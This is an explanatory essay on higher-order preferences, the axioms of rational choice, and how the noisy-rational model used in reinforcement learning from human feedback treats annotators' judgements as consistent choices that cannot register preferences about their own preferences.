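# Higher-order preferences and the assumption of rationality in models of human feedback

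## Preferences about preferences, the axioms of choice, and models of human feedback

A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Most preferences are about things or actions, such as preferring tea to coffee. But people also have preferences about their own tastes, such as wishing they enjoyed exercise or cared less about what the neighbours think. In the early 1970s, philosophers used such wishes to explain free will. Some psychologists have since interpreted them as signs of a motive to be rational, and some economists have treated them as a reason to doubt that anyone can measure preferences. That doubt now matters for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots on human judgements and treat each judgement as the choice of a mostly rational person.

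The stock example is a smoker who accepts a cigarette when a friend offers one and would be annoyed to go without. He prefers smoking to not smoking, which is a first-order preference, meaning a preference between actions. He also wants to become someone who would rather not smoke, and would do so if he could. This is a higher-order preference, because he would prefer to prefer not smoking.

### Persons, wantons and Jeffrey's notation

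The modern discussion begins with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt, a philosopher, wanted to know what separates persons from other creatures, and he did not think it was intelligence. Lecture notes on the paper from Pomona College collect his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition also requires wanting that first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act. To illustrate the difference between the last two, Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to act on it.

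Frankfurt's "wanton" is a creature without second-order volitions, meaning that it has desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. He counted all non-human animals as wantons, along with small children and some adults. He contrasted two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes the drug, he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own moved him. The other is a wanton, who may also have conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can be rational in the sense of reasoning well about how to get what it wants, which on his account is a separate capacity from criticising one's desires.

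Frankfurt wrote about desires. A person can desire one thing without comparing it to another, but a preference is always a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended Frankfurt's idea to preferences in an article called "Preference among Preferences". He used a connective, "pref". Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, puts it in the same grammatical category as the logician's sign for strict implication, which joins two sentences to make a third. Since the result is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref", and the nesting can continue to a third order or a fourth. The smoker's preferences can be written in this notation as follows.

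smoke pref abstain

(abstain pref smoke) pref (smoke pref abstain)

The upper line is his first-order preference and the lower line his higher-order one. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey's smoker as the first formal illustration of such a conflict. Ji, an economist, also distinguishes several attitudes that people often conflate in ordinary talk. Amy notices that the dishes are dirty. She may mind the dirt, which is a preference about an outcome. She may mind that her husband deliberately left them, which is a preference about his preferences. Or she may mind that he dislikes washing up even when he does it willingly, which is a complaint about his desires. For Ji, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one held it, whereas Frankfurt's doctor wanted the inner state itself. The smoker probably wants both to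 stop smoking and to stop wanting to smoke.

### Three axioms

Decision theorists judge whether preferences are rational by choice axioms, which are rules of consistency between choices. The axioms don't restrict what a person prefers, so someone can prefer mud to champagne as long as they do so consistently. Below, "X ≽ Y" means that the person likes X at least as much as Y.

Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, must like tea at least as much as cocoa.

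Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns menus. Write C(M) for the option that a person picks from menu M. If C(M) = X, and N is a smaller menu, drawn from M, on which X still appears, then C(N) = X. A diner who picks the pasta from a menu of pasta, chicken and fish should still pick the pasta when the kitchen runs out of fish. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name concerns voting and is a different rule.)

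The independence axiom concerns gambles. Let (P, p; R, 1−p) stand for a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise. Independence requires that if P ≽ Q, then (P, p; R, 1−p) ≽ (Q, p; R, 1−p) for any R and any p. Suppose a woman would rather win a week in Lisbon than a week in Oslo. Then she should like a raffle ticket with a 30% chance of Lisbon and a 70% chance of a toaster at least as much as one with a 30% chance of Oslo and a 70% chance of the same toaster.

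The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and he will pay a dollar for any swap he regards as an improvement. He starts with C. A dealer offers him B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. He accepts each trade and ends up with C again, three dollars poorer, and the dealer can start over. A collector who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first trade, so defenders of the axiom have had to design pumps that work on people with foresight. The argument for the other two axioms is simpler. Something that has no bearing on a comparison should not change it. The diner was not going to eat the fish, and the toaster comes with either raffle ticket at the same odds. But an extra item sometimes does bear on the comparison, as when fresh fish on the menu is evidence of a good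 kitchen and therefore of better pasta.

Accepting the axioms also has a mathematical benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It applies to a person who can rank any two gambles, whose rankings are transitive and obey independence, and who regards no prize as infinitely better than another. Some function u then gives each outcome x a number, and the person ranks gambles by their expected utility, Σ p(x)·u(x), the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. An observer can infer these numbers from enough of the person's choices.

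Each of these rules is open to dispute. The same entry describes the requirement that a person can rank any two options as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". Independence lost some of its standing after Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 drew attention to common attitudes towards risk and unknown odds that fit badly with it, and economists have since built several theories that drop it. Even transitivity has exceptions when choices are made over time. A foraging animal can sometimes eat better by choosing in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because the food available now is a clue to what will be available next. The axioms constrain only preferences held at one moment, so a man who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday has changed his mind without violating them.

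### Why the smoker breaks none of them

The smoker's two preferences do not contradict each other, though he seems at first to prefer both smoking and not smoking, which no coherent ordering permits. His first-order preference compares smoking with abstaining, while his higher-order preference compares preferring to smoke with preferring to abstain. Jeffrey's brackets make this difference explicit. Preferences can violate transitivity only when they share a term that links them, and these two share none.

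It is even possible to put everything into one ranking, provided that each option includes the craving or its absence. Suppose that the smoker's order, from best to worst, is:

1. abstaining without a craving
2. smoking with a craving
3. abstaining with a craving

A smoker can wish he did not want to smoke without violating any of the axioms of choice. He might assign 3 to having no craving and not smoking, 2 to having the craving and smoking, and 1 to having the craving and not smoking. Today he has the craving, so only the last two options are open to him, and he smokes. If he were offered a pill that abolished the craving, he would take it and stop smoking. His ranking is transitive because it is numerical. He satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if he always chooses the available option with the highest number, and he satisfies independence if he ranks gambles by their average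 number.

A smoker can rationally prefer not to want cigarettes if abstaining is worth more to him without a craving than with one. In the ranking above, his best option is to abstain without a craving, and his worst is to abstain with one. Someone might object that preferences help people get what they want, so a smoker who ranks smoking above abstaining should be glad of the preference that leads him to smoke. That follows only if abstaining is worth the same to him whether or not he has a craving. The objection does show that the higher-order preference needs some basis besides his present taste for cigarettes, such as his health or the kind of person he would like to be. The axioms don't determine whether those are good reasons.

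An inner struggle can involve only first-order desires. Ji recounts an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a person resists a piece of cake as a compromise between two such desires.

### What "rational" can mean

So a person can fall short of one ideal of rationality while meeting another. "Rationality" can mean consistency with the axioms of choice, or agreement between a person's first-order and higher-order preferences, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration. It can also mean responsiveness to reasons, that is, doing what the considerations for and against an action support.

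The smoker's preferences are consistent but not integrated. A wanton's preferences may also be consistent, and they never conflict with its higher-order preferences, but only because it has none. Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. His preferences agree at every level, yet he may still be ignoring excellent reasons to stop. The collector with the three paintings could wholeheartedly approve of his circular tastes, which would make him integrated but inconsistent. Anyone who copied the foraging animal would have good reasons for making intransitive choices.

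Evidence that people have or want one of these qualities is therefore weak evidence that they have or want the others. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has proposed a "master rationality motive", a general desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he thinks drives people to seek rational integration. Even if he is right, it would take a further argument to show that people satisfy the axioms of choice, or want to.

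### How developers learn from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write the goal down. No one has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic process in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, using examples of questions with good answers. Next, annotators compare different answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

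OpenAI established this recipe for language models with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which solves the same optimisation problem with fewer parts. In every version, the comparisons stand in for something that developers cannot observe, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". If developers optimise too hard for the score, it no longer reflects the quality of the answers.

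To turn verdicts into scores, developers need an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It starts from a reward function r, a numerical score that supposedly lies behind the annotator's judgements. The annotator picks the answer with the higher reward more often than the other, with random error. For two answers A and B:

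P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The left-hand side is the probability that the annotator picks A. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks the higher-reward answer. If A is one point better than B, she picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β increases, her error rate approaches zero. Her error rate also depends on the gap between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, she picks each answer half the time at any finite β.

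Developers then use the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. The standard version that Lambert gives omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picked B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Omitting β does no harm as long as it is the same for every annotator and every question, because the probability depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. Halving β and doubling every reward gap, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged.

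Developers who use this formula assume a good deal of consistency in the annotator. Each answer has one score, so the ranking underneath the errors cannot be circular. An annotator who picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, must pick A over C 88% of the time. The score of A is also the same whichever answer appears beside it, which corresponds to independence of irrelevant alternatives. The independence axiom comes in later, when developers train the language model for the highest average reward and so treat the scores as utilities that they may weight by probability. If real annotators have circular preferences, or change their ranking depending on which answers are offered, the model can only treat the discrepancy as random error.

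The reward model does not represent higher-order preferences. If an annotator who enjoys flattery but wishes she did not picks a flattering answer over a candid one, the reward model's score for flattering answers goes up. A colleague who enjoys flattery and is content to do so would make the same choice. Ji's model formalises this difficulty by showing that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a second-order preference from a first-order one as long as the menu stays fixed. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the worry to a minority of economists, citing Albert Hirschman, who hold that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences over their own preferences and over each other's. They add that RLHF does not reflect this view.

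A defender of the noisy-rational model could argue that people may have a higher-order preference to be rational, and that this justifies reading their feedback as rational choice. An annotator who contradicts herself would then have erred by her own standard, and developers who treat the contradiction as noise around a stable ranking would be treating her as the person she wants to be. This defence depends on what she means by being rational. The model requires consistent choices, but she may want to act on good reasons or to be at peace with her own tastes. The defence also depends on whether her wish to be rational affects the judgments she gives.

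## The case for a motive to be rational

A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes probably wants to be healthy. He may also want, more generally, to have good reasons for whatever he does. This general desire, if people have it, gives some support to the defence of the noisy-rational model, because an annotator who contradicts herself would want to know about it. The philosopher David Velleman argued that nobody could act in the full sense without such a desire. Stanovich turned this idea into a psychological hypothesis that the desire is stronger in some people than in others, and that its strength helps to explain how hard they work to make their preferences consistent with each other.

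### Velleman's missing agent

Velleman made his argument in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), starting from an account of action that philosophers usually credit to Donald Davidson. On this account, a person acts when a desire and a belief together cause behaviour. A man wants heroin, believes his dealer has some, and so walks to the dealer's house. Velleman thought this account covered the desire, the belief and the walk but left out the man's own part in the action. In another of his examples, he meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, loses his temper and ends the friendship. He realises afterwards that he had unknowingly resolved to end it before they met. A desire caused what he said, but it seems to him that the words came from his resentment rather than from him.

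Frankfurt held that an agent takes part in his action when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. The philosopher Gary Watson replied that a person can disown a second-order desire as easily as a first-order one. A man whose father taught him to despise idleness might want to want to work on Sundays, but regard that wish as his father's and not his own. Watson proposed that a person's values, rather than his second-order desires, explain his part in an action. But the man's contempt for idleness is a value, and he can disown that too. Velleman concluded that the explanation required a different kind of motive.

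1. When a person acts in the full sense, she does more than undergo her motives. She reviews them and adds her weight to one side.
2. Everything that happens in a mind consists of states and events that cause one another, so some state or event must do the reviewing and the adding.
3. A person can step back from any ordinary motive and ask whether to act on it. The motive that drives her to ask cannot be the one in question.
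4. So the state that plays the agent's part must be one that nobody can step back from.
5. Second-order desires and values do not qualify, because people can disown both.
6. The desire to act in accordance with reasons does qualify. Anyone who asks whether to go on acting on it is asking for reasons, so the desire is already behind the question.
7. This desire therefore plays the agent's part.

Suppose that a smoker's craving has a strength of 5 and his concern for his health has a strength of 4. If these were his only motives, he would smoke. But he reviews them and judges that his health is the better reason, and his desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 2 to that side, so he abstains. On Velleman's account, his abstaining is his own doing, because the motive that decided the outcome is the one that plays the role of the agent. With a craving of 8, he would have smoked against his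 better judgement, and he could have blamed the craving.

As Hussain (2004) points out in *The Guise of a Reason*, Velleman claimed only that agency could work through this motive, which would be enough to show that agents can exist in a world of causes. He did not claim to have found the motive in actual people.

### Some reason or the best reason

The step most open to doubt is the claim that nobody can step back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons, because the phrase has two meanings. It may mean a desire to act for some reason or other. A person could hardly lose that desire and still act deliberately, but it cannot settle which of her motives she acts on, since a craving and a concern for health each supply a reason. Or it may mean a desire to act for the best reasons. That desire could settle this, but people can lose it and remain agents. For example, a man who thinks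 he ought to go home may decide to have a fourth drink anyway and work out which bars are still open. He reasons competently about how to carry out a choice he considers unjustified. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that practical reasoning always aims at a justified action, a view that *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* rejects. Velleman needs one desire that is both inescapable and able to settle which motive a person acts on, and neither meaning provides one.

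A further difficulty arises in his later writings, where he describes the motive as an aim of self-knowledge. On this account, a consideration counts as a reason for an action if it helps to explain the action. In one of his examples, a person thinks that she wants to save a falling glass and that she could do so by extending her hand, so she concludes that she will extend it. Her desire and belief explain the movement, and the aim of self-knowledge favours doing what one can explain. Hussain objects that we can see that a consideration explains an action without seeing that it justifies the action. A craving, for example, explains an addict's visit to his dealer. If the motive only steers people towards behaviour that makes sense to them, an addict who understood himself could presumably satisfy it by going to his dealer every day.

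Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks that Velleman should not have looked for a state that plays the agent's part, because the agent is the whole human being. She describes a wowho puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening newspaper before catching the bus home. The woman does not deliberate much or express any deep values, but nothing is wrong with her agency, and we can explain what she does without adding a special motive. Hornsby allows that an addict falls short of full agency, but she takes this to mean that he falls short of an ideal, which includes self-control, sensitivity to circumstances and putting one's heart into what one does. People can fall short of this ideal in many ways and to different degrees.

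These objections weaken Velleman's conclusion more than the psychological hypothesis that Stanovich drew from it. Velleman needs every agent to have a desire to act for the best reasons, while the psychological hypothesis requires only that many people have this desire, some more strongly than others. Hornsby's account allows for this, since caring about reasons could be one of the qualities in which people differ.

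### From imagining a preference to wanting it

Stanovich adopted Velleman's phrase in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) and called the desire the master rationality motive. He wanted to explain how people come to criticise their own goals. On a narrow view, a person is rational if she pursues her goals effectively, whatever they are. The social theorist Jon Elster had argued for a broader view, on which rationality also depends on the goals themselves. Stanovich includes the search for rational integration, a term Nozick introduced in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), in this broader view. A person who lacks integration can achieve it by changing either her first-order or her higher-order preferences.

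To criticise a preference, a person has to be able to imagine a different one. Stanovich attributes this to mental decoupling, the ability to hold an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with the real one. A smoker can imagine preferring to abstain while he still prefers to smoke. He can then compare what he prefers now with what he would prefer if he were thinking about his whole life. Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish fast, automatic processes (Type 1), which supply a default response, from reasoning that can override it (Type 2). Type 2 processing supports hypothetical thinking and makes heavy demands on working memory, so a tired or distracted smoker should find it harder to consider which preference he would rather have.

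A person can imagine a different preference without having any interest in adopting it. A novelist may imagine the desires of a saint or a murderer in detail and never ask which of her own are worth keeping. Stanovich therefore separates decoupling, the ability to imagine such alternatives, from the motive to start criticizing one's own preferences. His distinction allows for two kinds of wanton, the infant who cannot represent a desire it lacks and the adult who can but does not bother to examine his own.

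In the fifth chapter of *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), Stanovich writes that once the smoker has a higher-order preference, it competes with his first-order preference for control of what he does. He notices the conflict and feels alienated from his own choices. People can have this feeling without being weak-willed. Someone who has supported diversity and inclusion all her life may still recoil from a disfigured person and dislike herself for it. Stanovich thinks such conflicts pressure people to change.

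The best argument for a general motive is that particular values seem to leave something unexplained. A concern for his health explains why the smoker would rather not want cigarettes, but not why he treats the conflict between his craving and his wish as a problem to resolve. He could instead smoke on some days, regret it on others and think no more about it. His concern for his health also doesn't explain why he worries about his temper and his spending. A single desire to have good reasons would explain all of these. A sceptic will reply that each worry has its own value behind it, such as kindness or thrift, which makes a general motive unnecessary.

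### The smoker's third judgement

People can also judge their higher-order preferences. Stanovich's example is a reluctant smoker called John. Let S stand for his first-order preference for smoking and H for his higher-order preference against it. When John compares the two, he may reach either of these third-order judgements, in Jeffrey's notation:

H pref S

S pref H

If John prefers H to S, he ratifies his wish to stop wanting cigarettes. This adds to the pressure to change his first-order preference, and he becomes more likely to join a programme for quitting, consult his doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he prefers S to H, he still wishes he did not want to smoke, but the wish matters less to him than smoking does. Stanovich suspects that John will then take no strong steps to quit, and that his conviction in the wish may weaken. Eventually he may prefer to smoke and be content with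 that preference.

John achieves rational integration in both outcomes, whether he becomes a non-smoker who is glad of it or Frankfurt's willing addict. A desire for integration therefore cannot settle which preference he should give up, and he needs reasons for that. Velleman would agree. He has criticised Plato and Frankfurt for treating inner conflict as the basic problem of agency, on the grounds that animals have conflicting motives too. If the master rationality motive is the desire that Velleman described, inner agreement is at most a by-product of satisfying it.

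John's third judgement is odd because it compares S with H, and he can and does have both. His other preferences compare things that exclude each other, such as smoking and abstaining. Stanovich explains the case in which John prefers S by saying that the wish is weaker than the preference for smoking. If preferring S means only that, John has not made a third judgement but has two preferences, one stronger than the other. A clearer third-order preference would compare having the wish with being rid of it. For example, John might decide that his colleagues' disapproval is the only reason he wants to stop wanting cigarettes, and that he would rather not pick up his wishes from colleagues. He would then have a reason to drop the wish, however strong it was.

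Philosophers have tended to treat the highest level that a person reaches as her true self. Stanovich disagrees, because a higher-order preference can do as much harm as a craving, as when someone joins a sect and learns to wish that she did not love her family. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair a rotten boat at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, John can use his concern for his health to criticise his craving, and later use his enjoyment of life to criticise his concern for his health. He has no guarantee that the motive he is relying on at any moment is sound. The image also suggests a gap in Velleman's argument. A person cannot review a motive while she is using it to review others, but it does not follow that any one motive is always exempt, because she can review each in turn, just as the sailors can eventually replace every plank.

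### A disposition and not an ability

Stanovich classes the master rationality motive as a thinking disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how a person uses her mind. He contrasts dispositions with cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure. Ability affects how well a smoker can hold an imagined preference in mind while he compares it with his own, and disposition affects whether he starts the comparison at all. An intelligence test reveals little about this disposition because the examiner has already set the problem and told everyone to try hard, whereas the smoker has to decide for himself to examine his desires. If Stanovich is right, some very intelligent people will have badly integrated preferences because they have never examined them.

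Most of the evidence for separating rationality from intelligence comes from people's performance on reasoning problems. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about .20 to .35. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found a higher correlation of .54 between rationality and intelligence. They estimated the abilities behind the test scores, a method that removes measurement error and so tends to raise correlations. At .54, the two shared about 29% of their variation. Dispositions could explain some of the other 71%, but so may people's knowledge of probability. None of these problems measures a desire to act for reasons, since a person can solve them for money or because she enjoys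 puzzles.

### Trying to measure the motive

In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive*, Stanovich suggested that the motive might be measurable, citing preliminary research into related constructs. The most closely related construct in his own work is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's opinions and to revise them. He and Richard West published a questionnaire for it in 1997, and many researchers have used versions of it since. People who score highly do better on most tests of rational thinking. One exception, which Stanovich has acknowledged, is "myside" thinking, the habit of treating evidence more favorably when it supports one's own side. The scores do not predict who avoids this habit, so people can sincerely endorse open-mindedness and be no more even-handed than anyone else.

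No later study appears to have validated a scale for the master rationality motive. To validate one, researchers would have to show that people's scores stay fairly stable over time, differ from their scores for intelligence and open-mindedness, and predict who notices a conflict between levels of preference and does something about it. Until someone does this, Stanovich's claim that the motive explains differences in how far people seek integration is a conjecture.

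The best evidence from a neighbouring scale comes from *Moralized Rationality* (Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka, 2016). The researchers wanted to distinguish people who consider it important to be rational themselves from people who consider rationality a moral virtue. They wrote 22 statements for each attitude and asked 300 Americans online how far they agreed with them. Removing repeat participants and people who answered implausibly fast left 283. The answers formed two clusters that matched the two attitudes and correlated at only .30. The researchers kept the statements that fitted best, seven about personal importance and ten about morality. Both scales were internally consistent, with reliabilities of .89 and .92 out of a possible 1. In a second sample of 479 people, the two-part structure fitted the answers only reasonably well, and some measures of fit missed the recommended levels.

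This work bears on the objection that any questionnaire about the motive to be rational may measure admiration for rationality instead. People who admire fitness will tend to agree that they like exercise, and people who admire rationality will tend to agree that they like to have reasons for what they do. Similarly, the smoker's wish may reflect only a belief that it is good to be the sort of person who disapproves of smoking.

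Ståhl and colleagues' two scales can, to some extent, distinguish people who want to be rational from people who want others to be rational. In a matched pair of items from a survey codebook, people say whether being sceptical of claims without evidence is "important to me personally" (*Importance of Rationality*) and whether it "is a moral virtue" (*Moralisation of Rationality*). *Epistemic values and the Big Five* reports that the two scales predict different things, which would be unexpected if both measured only admiration for rationality. The personal scale alone has a distinctive link with analytic thinking, while the moral scale alone has a distinctive link with judging people who hold irrational beliefs harshly and wanting to keep away from them.

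It is harder to show that the first group has a motive. A person may say that rationality is important to her because she likes to think of herself as rational, or because she is good at analytic thinking and values what she is good at. These scales also concern beliefs, whereas Stanovich's motive concerns desires. An accountant could demand evidence for every claim and never ask whether she should want a bigger house. A better test would look at behaviour. For example, researchers could show people that two of their wishes conflict, and record who spends unpaid time working out which to keep.

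### Wanting reasons and wanting consistency

Even if researchers found that the motive was strong and common, it might not be a desire for consistent choices. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. She prefers the first to the second because it is closer to work, the second to the third because it is quieter, and the third to the first because it is cheaper. She has a good reason for each preference, but together the preferences violate transitivity.

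A defender of the motive can reply that the renter would want to break the circle once she noticed it. She cannot live in all three flats, and her reasons so far do not settle which to rent. If she consistently weighs the journey to work against noise and rent, she will end up with a ranking. She also has a practical reason to want one, because a dealer could use her circular preferences as a money pump. On this view, people want consistency because they want good reasons. They should also be more willing to accept an axiom the better they understand it, which psychologists call the understanding/acceptance principle.

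The reply is convincing for circular preferences, but it is weaker when people think they have a good reason to break an axiom. Someone who violates independence may explain that she would bitterly regret gambling away a certain prize. If she still considers this a good reason after hearing the case for the axiom, a desire to act according to reasons will lead her to keep her choice. The motive therefore supports the axioms only if she finds the arguments for them persuasive.

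People's ideas of what is rational may not match rational integration either. In *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, decisions in favour of a moral duty received higher average ratings for rationality than decisions against it, even when the decisions for duty went against the person's own value judgement and the decisions against duty agreed with it. Only 19 people had decided for duty against their own judgement, so this is weak evidence. But anyone who thinks this way could try hard to be rational and still act against her own values.

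Stanovich's argument does not depend on the motive making people consistent, and he later argued that evaluating one's own preferences can make choices less consistent. An annotator with a strong desire to act for reasons could therefore give good reasons for all her judgements, including those that the noisy-rational model counts as errors.

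## The case that higher-order preferences serve values rather than consistency

People who criticise their own desires rarely complain that the desires are inconsistent. A woman who wishes she were less envious thinks envy is petty, and she would think so even if her envious choices satisfied every axiom of rational choice. Some philosophers conclude that higher-order preferences express values, meaning ideas about what is worthy or what sort of person to be. Trying to live up to these values may even make someone's choices less consistent, since old desires seldom disappear at once. If so, developers cannot defend the noisy-rational model by saying that annotators want to be consistent, because annotators may instead want to be generous, fair or brave.

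### Worth and identification

The philosopher Charles Taylor developed a well-known version of this view in the 1970s. He accepted Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their desires, but he distinguished two ways of assessing a desire. In weak evaluation, a person asks only what she wants more, such as a holiday in the mountains or one by the sea. In strong evaluation, she judges the desire itself to be noble or base, generous or petty. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) calls strong evaluation Taylor's central concept.

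To tell them apart, Taylor asked why the person cannot have both options. The holidaymaker gives up the mountains because she has only one week off, and with a second week she could do both. More time would not help a soldier who is tempted to desert, because he wants to be brave and deserting is part of what he means by cowardice. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor added that people take such standards to hold regardless of what they want. If the soldier stopped caring about courage and deserted without qualms, his preferences would be consistent, but by his present standards he would have become a worse man. A desire for consistency does not explain why he would dread this.

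Some higher-order preferences involve no strong evaluation. A dieter may wish he disliked chocolate merely because dieting would then be easier. Frankfurt's account covers such cases because it does not require a judgement of worth. He cared about whether a person identifies with a desire, meaning that she treats it as her own and wants it to move her. A man can identify with his love of football without thinking it noble.

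A person can also identify with conflicting desires. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a conference paper on models of the economic agent, describes people who alternate between preferences because they have several roles or goals. For example, a surgeon who is also a father might accept an extra shift when a colleague mentions the waiting list, and refuse the same shift when she mentions the weekend. He may feel that he was being himself both times, even though his answer changed with the wording, which looks like a simple error.

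### An apple, a coin and a football

Stanovich writes in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* that humans are "often less rational than bees in an axiomatic sense", in a passage reproduced in the web post *Stanovich on CEV*. One reason he gives is that the struggle to bring levels of preference into agreement can make first-order preferences less stable, so that context affects them more. His earlier book *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) has a section on why rats, pigeons and chimps are more rational than humans.

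In a 2013 paper, he gave three reasons why the axioms are easier for creatures with simpler minds to follow. Humans respond to more features of the context, they value actions for what they symbolise, and, as strong evaluators, they struggle against some of their own desires.

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of contextual complexity. A dinner guest who would like an apple takes one when there are two in the bowl, but politely takes nothing when only one is left.

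from {apple 1, apple 2, nothing} he picks apple 1

from {apple 1, nothing} he picks nothing

He appears to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires him to pick apple 1 from the smaller menu if he picks it from the larger one. A hungry rat would eat the apple both times and so obey the axiom.

Symbolic complexity concerns what an action stands for, a kind of value that Nozick called symbolic utility. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She values the toss because it expresses equal regard for the children. "Abi" and "Ben" denote the outcomes in which Abigail and Benjamin, respectively, get the treat.

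Ben ≽ Abi

(Ben, ½; Ben, ½) ≽ (Abi, ½; Ben, ½)

The upper line is true because she is indifferent, and the lower line follows from it by the independence axiom. In the lower line, the gamble on the left gives Benjamin the treat for certain, and the gamble on the right is the coin toss. So she should like giving Benjamin the treat at least as much as tossing the coin, but she prefers to toss the coin.

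Stanovich illustrates the strong evaluator's struggle with his own example in *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, published by Big Questions Online. A man watches a documentary about Pakistani children who sew footballs instead of going to school, and he vows that someone should do something about it. Two weeks later, he finds himself in a sports shop avoiding the more expensive union-made ball. His higher-order preference not to prefer cheaper products now conflicts with what he does.

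Suppose the shop sells a £10 ball of unknown origin, a £15 ball from a firm that promises to inspect its suppliers, and a £20 union-made ball. Offered the £10 and £15 balls, he saves five pounds and tells himself that inspections achieve little. Offered the £15 and £20 balls, he saves five pounds again. But when he has to choose between the £10 ball and the union-made one, the contrast reminds him of the children and he pays the extra ten pounds. Write "X ≻ Y" for a strict preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as X ≽ Y without Y ≽ X. His preferences are then:

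£10 ball ≻ £15 ball ≻ £20 ball ≻ £10 ball

This circle violates transitivity. A shopper who cared only about price would buy the cheapest ball every time and be perfectly consistent.

### What redescription costs

A defender of the axioms can reply that these descriptions of the options leave out what the people care about. When the bowl holds one apple, the guest can take the last apple or leave it for someone else. When it holds two, he can take one without taking the last, so he has not changed his mind about taking the last apple. Similarly, the mother distinguishes between Benjamin winning the treat in a fair toss and Benjamin getting it because she picked him. Once the description includes this difference, the certain treat is no longer one of the outcomes of the coin toss, and the derivation fails. Stanovich and West (2000) allow for this kind of explanation in *Individual differences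 in reasoning*, noting that a participant may understand a task differently from the experimenter.

Unfortunately, the same method can excuse any choice at all. The shopper's circle disappears if each ball counts as a different option depending on which ball is next to it:

£10 (beside £15) ≻ £15 (beside £10)

£15 (beside £20) ≻ £20 (beside £15)

£20 (beside £10) ≻ £10 (beside £20)

These lines mention six options, and no two lines share one, so transitivity cannot link them. The collector with the three paintings could defend himself in the same way, but he would still have paid the dealer three dollars. If any redescription is allowed, any set of preferences satisfies the axioms, so satisfying them is no achievement. A reward model that scored each answer separately against each possible rival could fit any set of judgements, but developers could not use it to predict a comparison that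 annotators had not yet made.

So the defender needs a rule about which redescriptions to allow. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The guest's distinction passes because taking the last apple is rude and taking one of several is not. It is harder to see why a £10 ball should be worth more beside a £15 ball than beside a £20 one. But this rule requires someone to judge which preferences are rational before applying the axioms, so the axioms lose much of their appeal as a neutral test that people can pass whatever they value.

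Another option is to require that a redescription predict further choices. If the guest really has a rule about last portions, he should also leave the last biscuit, and he should take the apple if his host brings in another bowl. An explanation invented to fit a single choice makes no such predictions.

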